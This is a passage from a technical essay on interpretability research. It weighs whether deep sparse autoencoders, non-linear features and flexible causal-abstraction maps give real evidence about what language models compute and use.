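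1. Run the deep SAE on a large body of text and record whether the latent is active on each token.
2. Find the direction w and threshold t for which the rule w·x > t best predicts this activity.
3. Measure the F1 score on new text, preferably with unfamiliar combinations of topics.
4. Do the same for latents from a shallow SAE of similar sparsity, for comparison.

Accuracy would be misleading because latents are rarely active. In O'Neill and colleagues' MLP SAE, the average live latent was active on about 0.24% of tokens, so a rule that always predicts "inactive" would be 99.76% accurate. The test also needs a lot of text, because a sample of 100,000 tokens would contain only about 240 active examples to fit the 768 weights of w. Ten million tokens would contain about 24,000.

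The shallow SAE provides a baseline score. If its latents use ReLU, a perfect rule exists by construction. Top-k latents may score below 1 even in a shallow SAE, because whether a latent is active also depends on how strongly the others respond.

If the linear rule predicts a deep latent well, the extra layers were not needed to detect it, because a shallow encoder with the right weights could have had nearly the same latent, even if training did not find it. This would rule out a pattern that only the deep encoder computed, but the latent could still group several features that usually occur together, since a linear rule can detect such groups. It could also be a by-product like Marks's XORs. An online code for the latent's activity might help identify by-products, because a faint direction should take more examples to learn.

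If the rule fails, either the encoder computed a new combination or it removed interference between superposed features. A second step could help tell these apart by keeping one direction for all texts but letting the threshold differ between contexts. For the weak feature above, readings along g₂ are:

| Other feature present | Weak feature absent | Weak feature present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.4 |
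| First or third | −0.5 | −0.1 |

A threshold of 0.2 works in the first row and −0.3 in the second. The interference shifts the readings, but the feature always adds the same direction. "Exactly one" has no such direction. Its latent becomes active when the French direction is added to a text that is not a contract or removed from one that is. The probe would therefore have to give the French direction a positive weight for non-contracts and a negative weight for contracts.

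The second step only works if researchers choose the relevant contexts. If they never separate contracts from other texts, they may not notice the reversal. But if they use too many contexts, the thresholds alone could predict much of the latent's activity, so they should require the probe to outperform a version that uses the context but not the activation. A concept that the network represents as a curve could also fail both steps even though the encoder didn't invent it.

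## Whether the model uses what a deep autoencoder finds

A linear probe can show that an activation contains a property, but not that the model's later layers use it. To test for use, researchers change the activation while the model runs and see how the output changes. With an SAE, they can do this one latent at a time, but a deep decoder makes the resulting change harder to interpret.

### Changing one latent

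Ablation sets a latent to zero on tokens where it is active. Steering sets it to some other value, often on tokens where it would normally be inactive. Let f be the decoder, z the original code, and z′ the code after a researcher has changed latent i by δ. Because reconstructions are imperfect, it is cleanest to add only the difference between the two decoded vectors to the original activation:

x′ = x + f(z′) − f(z)

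With a linear decoder, changing latent i by δ moves the activation by δdᵢ, where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, because the contributions of all the other latents cancel. The activation therefore always moves along the same direction, by an amount proportional to δ.

With a non-linear decoder, the difference depends on the rest of the code. Take the two-latent code from earlier, in which z₁ stands for "French or a contract, but not both" and z₂ for "contract". If g₁ is the French direction and g₂ the contract direction, a decoder with one hidden layer can rebuild all four kinds of text:

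f(z) = [ReLU(z₁ − z₂) + ReLU(z₂ − z₁)]g₁ + z₂g₂

Changing z₁ then has these effects:

| Text | Code (z₁, z₂) | Reconstruction | Change if z₁ is set to 0 | Change if z₁ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, not a contract | (1, 0) | g₁ | −g₁ | +g₁ |
| Contract, not French | (1, 1) | g₂ | +g₁ | +g₁ |
| French contract | (0, 1) | g₁ + g₂ | none | −g₁ |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | none | +g₁ |

Ablating the latent removes "French" from some texts and adds it to others. On a contract that isn't French, raising and lowering the latent have the same effect. If the two kinds of text that activate the latent are equally common, the average change from ablation is zero, even though each change is large.

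These interventions could still appear to succeed. If the model uses the French direction to determine the language of its next word, ablating z₁ will change that language systematically, even though the model has no unit for "exactly one". The later layers receive only the changed activation, so the experiment tests the vector that the researcher added or removed, not the latent's description. One control would be to make the same change with shallow latents. If a shallow "French" latent reproduces every effect of the deep one, the interventions provide no evidence that the model uses the more complicated concept.

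A linear decoder gives each latent a fixed direction, even when the encoder is deep. Steering tests that direction, but it doesn't test whether the encoder activates the latent on the right texts, because the researcher sets zᵢ by hand. A latent that adds the French direction will steer the model towards French just as well even if the encoder activates it on the wrong texts.

### What non-linear layers do to circuits

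Researchers also want to trace circuits, the chains of latents through which a model computes something. Shallow SAEs make part of this easy. If latent i at one layer has decoder direction dᵢ, and latent j at a later layer has encoder direction eⱼ, the first directly contributes zᵢ(eⱼ · dᵢ) to the second. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same on every token. A deep decoder has no fixed dᵢ and a deep encoder has no fixed eⱼ, so the strength of the connection must be recomputed for each token.

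Logan Riggs, a co-author of Cunningham and colleagues' early SAE paper, raised this problem in the comments on *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*. He pointed out that a normal SAE has one non-linearity, while Abraham's has three if there is one non-sparse layer on each side. In response, Abraham conceded the limitation mentioned earlier, though he thought that giving up circuit analysis "might be okay" in return for more meaningful latents. That may be reasonable for someone cataloguing what a model's activations contain, but circuit analysis is one of the main ways to find out whether the model uses a latent.

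Early on, Abraham tried non-linear layers in the encoder alone, partly because a linear output might fit into other analyses. He set that version aside because its dead latents responded differently to design changes, and because he thought it would be more surprising to find interpretable latents with non-linear layers in both the encoder and the decoder.

He also left the ablation test for future work. His "knee-jerk" expectation was that ablating deep latents would not change the model's behaviour predictably, but he suggested that researchers might be able to predict the effects by reasoning about linear features in the SAE's own activation space. Both can be true of the example above. Knowing only that the latent means "exactly one" is not enough to tell whether ablating it will add French or remove it, but anyone who knows the whole code and the decoder can calculate the change exactly.

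### Features that need more than one direction

A non-linear decoder would be easier to justify if networks used features that are not single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such features. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into statistically independent parts or into parts that do not occur together. Latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, but points on a circle do not, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

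To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped similar dictionary directions from shallow SAEs, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger language model.

They then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, while guessing would give about 7 and 12. GPT-2 has clear circles but doesn't successfully use them for this task, so finding a clear shape in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model uses it.

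For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues tested use directly:

1. They reduced the activations on the day or month token to their five main directions of variation and fitted a circle within them.
2. They moved the point for, say, Monday to the place on the circle where Thursday belongs.
3. They set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, so that no other part of the activation could reveal the original day.
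4. They let the model finish and compared its preference for the old answer with its preference for the new one.

In early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about that other day. Further tests in Mistral, using points inside and outside the circle, suggested that the model reads the day from the angle.

Intervening in the plane that the SAE had found also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it made the model favour the new answer by an average of 2.01 logits (the scores from which a model computes its word probabilities), compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. When both planes were reused two layers earlier, the SAE's plane still gave 2.32 logits in favour of the new answer, while the directly fitted one had practically no effect. Because the intervention moved the model to a particular predicted answer,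 it is much stronger evidence that the model uses the plane than a clear description of the plane would be.

A single steering direction handles such a circle badly. If Monday is at angle zero on a circle of radius one and the other days follow at intervals of about 51 degrees, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is roughly (−0.4, 0.8). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.9, 0.4), gives (−1.3, 1.2), whose angle lies between Wednesday and Thursday, so the vector that moves Monday forward by a day moves Thursday slightly back. A non-linear decoder could instead have one latent for the angle, and raising it by a seventh of a turn would always move one day forward. To do this, the direction the decoder writes would have to change from day to day.

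But these circles don't require depth. Engels and colleagues stress that the circles are still linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Two fixed directions can reconstruct every point on a circle, and shallow SAEs found the circles. The result supports interpreting latents in groups more than it supports adding hidden layers. It is also unclear how common such features are, since Engels and colleagues found few others they could interpret and did not know why.

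### A code in layers of magnitude

Small recurrent networks can learn representations that are not linear even in this wider sense. In 2024, Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found what they called "onion" representations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes these as vectors whose direction stores which symbol it is and whose order of magnitude stores its position. If a symbol occurs twice, the vectors for both occurrences lie on the same line.

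Suppose that the first position has strength 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then becomes

1.01g_A + 0.1g_B

To tell whether the third symbol is A, a reader has to distinguish 1.01 from 1.00 and 0.01 from 0. If A and B are the only symbols, no single threshold can do both. A network can do it by reading off the largest contribution, subtracting it, and then reading the next.

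A deep encoder could imitate those steps, but the usual SAE loss would not favor doing so. One latent for A and one for B already reconstruct every sequence perfectly, with at most two active latents. Separate latents for "A in first place" and "A in third place" would write the same direction and make the code less sparse. So the network uses the positions, but the loss does not favor representing them in an SAE with a linear decoder, however deep the encoder is.

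According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a variable non-linearly and has been shown to use it in that form. They mention a model trained on the game Othello that at first seemed to represent the board non-linearly, until later work found linear structure. Non-linear features may still exist in language models, since most studies have searched with linear tools, but deep decoders currently lack the kind of evidence that the weekday circles provide for planes.

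### What shallow autoencoders fail to rebuild

The error that shallow SAEs leave is another possible sign of non-linear structure. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. They call the unpredictable part "nonlinear" error, and report that it contains fewer features that the SAE has yet to learn than the predictable part does. Replacing the encoder with a search for a better code reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, which suggests that more accurate inference alone won't remove it.

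"Nonlinear" here describes how the error depends on the activation, not necessarily how the network stores its features. A shallow SAE has thresholds, so its errors can be nonlinear even when every feature is a direction. Suppose the activation is ag₁ + bg₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the directions of two features and their strengths a and b are each either 0 or 1. If the encoder misses the second feature whenever the first is present, and the decoder writes the true directions, the error is ab·g₂. No linear function of the activation can predict the product ab exactly.

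Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that SAEs miss information about how concepts combine. For example, "surprise" together with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. Claflin therefore adds a separate component to a top-k SAE to help rebuild the activation from the sparse code. This component has a linear part and a non-linear part that starts from products of pairs of latents, much like PolySAE's decoder.

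On the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, training everything together lowered the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162 and reduced the distortion of the model's next-word predictions by about 52%. But the linear part alone reduced the distortion by 50.9% and the non-linear part alone by 8.6%, so adding the non-linear part to the linear one reduced it by only about one more percentage point.

The linear part, as Claflin defines it, is a second linear decoder applied to the same code. The sum of two linear decoders is a linear decoder, so an ordinary SAE could in principle achieve the same gain. The gain may simply mean that the baseline SAE, trained on 5 million tokens, was undertrained. Claflin also reports an error of 0.136 for an SAE of the same size trained earlier in the project, which would be lower than the joint model's error if both are on the same scale.

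For the interventions, Claflin trained a second SAE inside the non-linear component of an earlier version, whose parts were trained one after another. Of its 7,500 latents, number 4022 differed most in activity between texts that varied in formality and emotion. Claflin fixed this latent at several values and measured how the model's logits changed for four sets of words, including formal, neutral words like "therefore" and casual, emotional words like "totally". The changes were not the sum of separate effects of formality and emotion (p = 0.027 for the interaction). Changing the linear weights produced no such interaction, and neither did changing a latent that had not responded to the differences between the texts.

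This shows that the latent can affect the model's output, but an interaction between sets of words does not require a non-linear feature. A single fixed direction that lowers the scores of casual, emotional words and leaves the other three sets alone would produce the same kind of interaction. The linear weights tested in Claflin's controls had no such effect, but that doesn't rule out other directions. The evidence also rests mainly on one latent with a modest p-value. The latent's meaning is unclear, since the strongest activations of these latents were mostly on words like "that" and punctuation marks.

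### A map from any network to any algorithm

Interventions that work exactly as predicted can also mislead if the map between activations and latents is flexible enough. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show this for causal abstraction, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if the two respond in the same way to matching interventions. The usual test works as follows:

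1. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and use a reversible map φ to turn each activation into a code of the same length.
2. Take the part of the code that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables, and copy it from the source to the base.
3. Turn the mixed code back into an activation with the inverse of φ, and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the output is the one the algorithm would give after the same swap.

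The share of matching outputs is called interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers train φ to make it high, usually allowing only rotations. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect φ exists for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
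- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because every input has its own activation, φ can map each one separately. The mixed codes in step 3 need not belong to any real input, so φ can map each of them to whichever activation produces the desired output. Such a map is in effect a lookup table for the right answers, similar to the earlier example of a single latent that could index a whole dataset. Sutter and colleagues call it "a form of extreme overfitting".

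The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to learn one. In their first task, a network had to decide whether the objects in two pairs matched in both pairs or in neither. When the map was a rotation, a trained three-layer network seemed to hold the intermediate comparisons in its early layers but much less clearly in the third. With a non-linear map, this difference disappeared. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network.

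The second task used Pythia language models and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. A 410-million-parameter model started to learn this task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer φ the interventions worked almost perfectly throughout training and even before it began. The theorem assumes that the network can already solve the task, so these results go beyond it. They show that a flexible φ can supply a computation that the network has not learned.

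The result has exceptions. On the first task, no map did better than about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Further tests suggested that the non-linear map was too small. On the second task, the learned map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. Rotations followed the language model's progress much more closely than non-linear maps did. Sutter and colleagues thought this suggested linear representations but could not give a principled reason for preferring them. They see the dilemma as a return of the dispute over how powerful a probe should be.

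### Replies, and a problem with linear maps

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are even willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some reversible map can align with it, because the map does give control over the network's output. But they deny that every such implementation explains what the network does, because a good explanation should predict behaviour on untested inputs, and an artificial map is unlikely to do that. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict when a model would succeed at altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency.

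The failure on new names supports this reply. Multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps for the copying algorithm, but they learned the maps for the other algorithms well. Geiger and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that even these networks could not learn the required maps. The learned maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so testing on held-out text of the same kind isn't enough.

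A linear map can also make a model appear to use a feature that it doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a map that joins two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. They trained a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation on Pythia-1B, and it made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, which no competent model of English should do.

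For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, with values (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman". The first represents gender and does not affect the verb. The second makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. The map measures the activation along the diagonal between the two axes. Copying the diagonal measurement from "woman" to "man" adds (1, 1) to the activation for "man", which becomes (0, 0.5), and the verb turns plural. The two activations differed only in gender, but that difference determined how far the copy moved the verb coordinate.

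*Parasite Features* also includes a more realistic case, in Llama 3.1 8B. The same kind of map found a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition, and intervening on it changed the answer as expected. But removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model can evidently add without them, although other parts may have compensated. An intervention that produces the right output is therefore more convincing if removing the same part also damages the behaviour that part is supposed to explain.

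### Which deep autoencoders this affects

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes the goal of SAEs as finding a causal abstraction of a network, so the dilemma is relevant to them. But researchers train an SAE to reconstruct activations from sparse codes, and its loss doesn't reward successful interventions. So if intervening on a latent has the predicted effect, that is stronger evidence than the same success with a map trained to produce it. This advantage shrinks if researchers search thousands of latents for one that fits, or retrain the SAE until its interventions match a hypothesis.

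SAEs with hidden layers on both sides come closest to Sutter and colleagues' maps. Their decoders can map each combination of latents to a different activation, much as the lookup table does. But ordinary training only fits the decoder to codes that real activations produce. Ablating or steering a latent may create a code that never occurred in training, and the result is then more likely to be unpredictable than falsely successful. This is less of a risk for PolySAE, because its decoder allows only a restricted set of interactions between latents.

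The theorem's construction does not work for SAEs with a deep encoder and a linear decoder. Changing latent i can only move the activation along its decoder direction dᵢ, so the destination cannot be set separately for every pair of inputs. The same is true of stacked designs in which each latent writes a fixed direction.

These designs could still have parasite features. *Parasite Features* suggests, without testing it, that an SAE might merge a direction that separates inputs with one that steers outputs. A deep encoder would make more such pairings possible, because it can respond to properties that no single direction separates. For example, one latent could detect text that is either French or a contract, but not both, and write a direction that makes the model more polite. Steering with that latent would work, even though the property it detects has nothing to do with politeness in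 the model.

Reconstruction limits this, because the direction a latent writes has to help rebuild the activations on which the latent is active. If texts with exactly one of the two properties are no more polite than others, adding the politeness direction makes the reconstruction worse, and training should remove it. If they happen to be more polite in the training data, the pairing can survive. Researchers could look for accidental pairings by testing the latent on texts where the association does not hold, and by checking whether ablating it there still changes how polite the model's output is.
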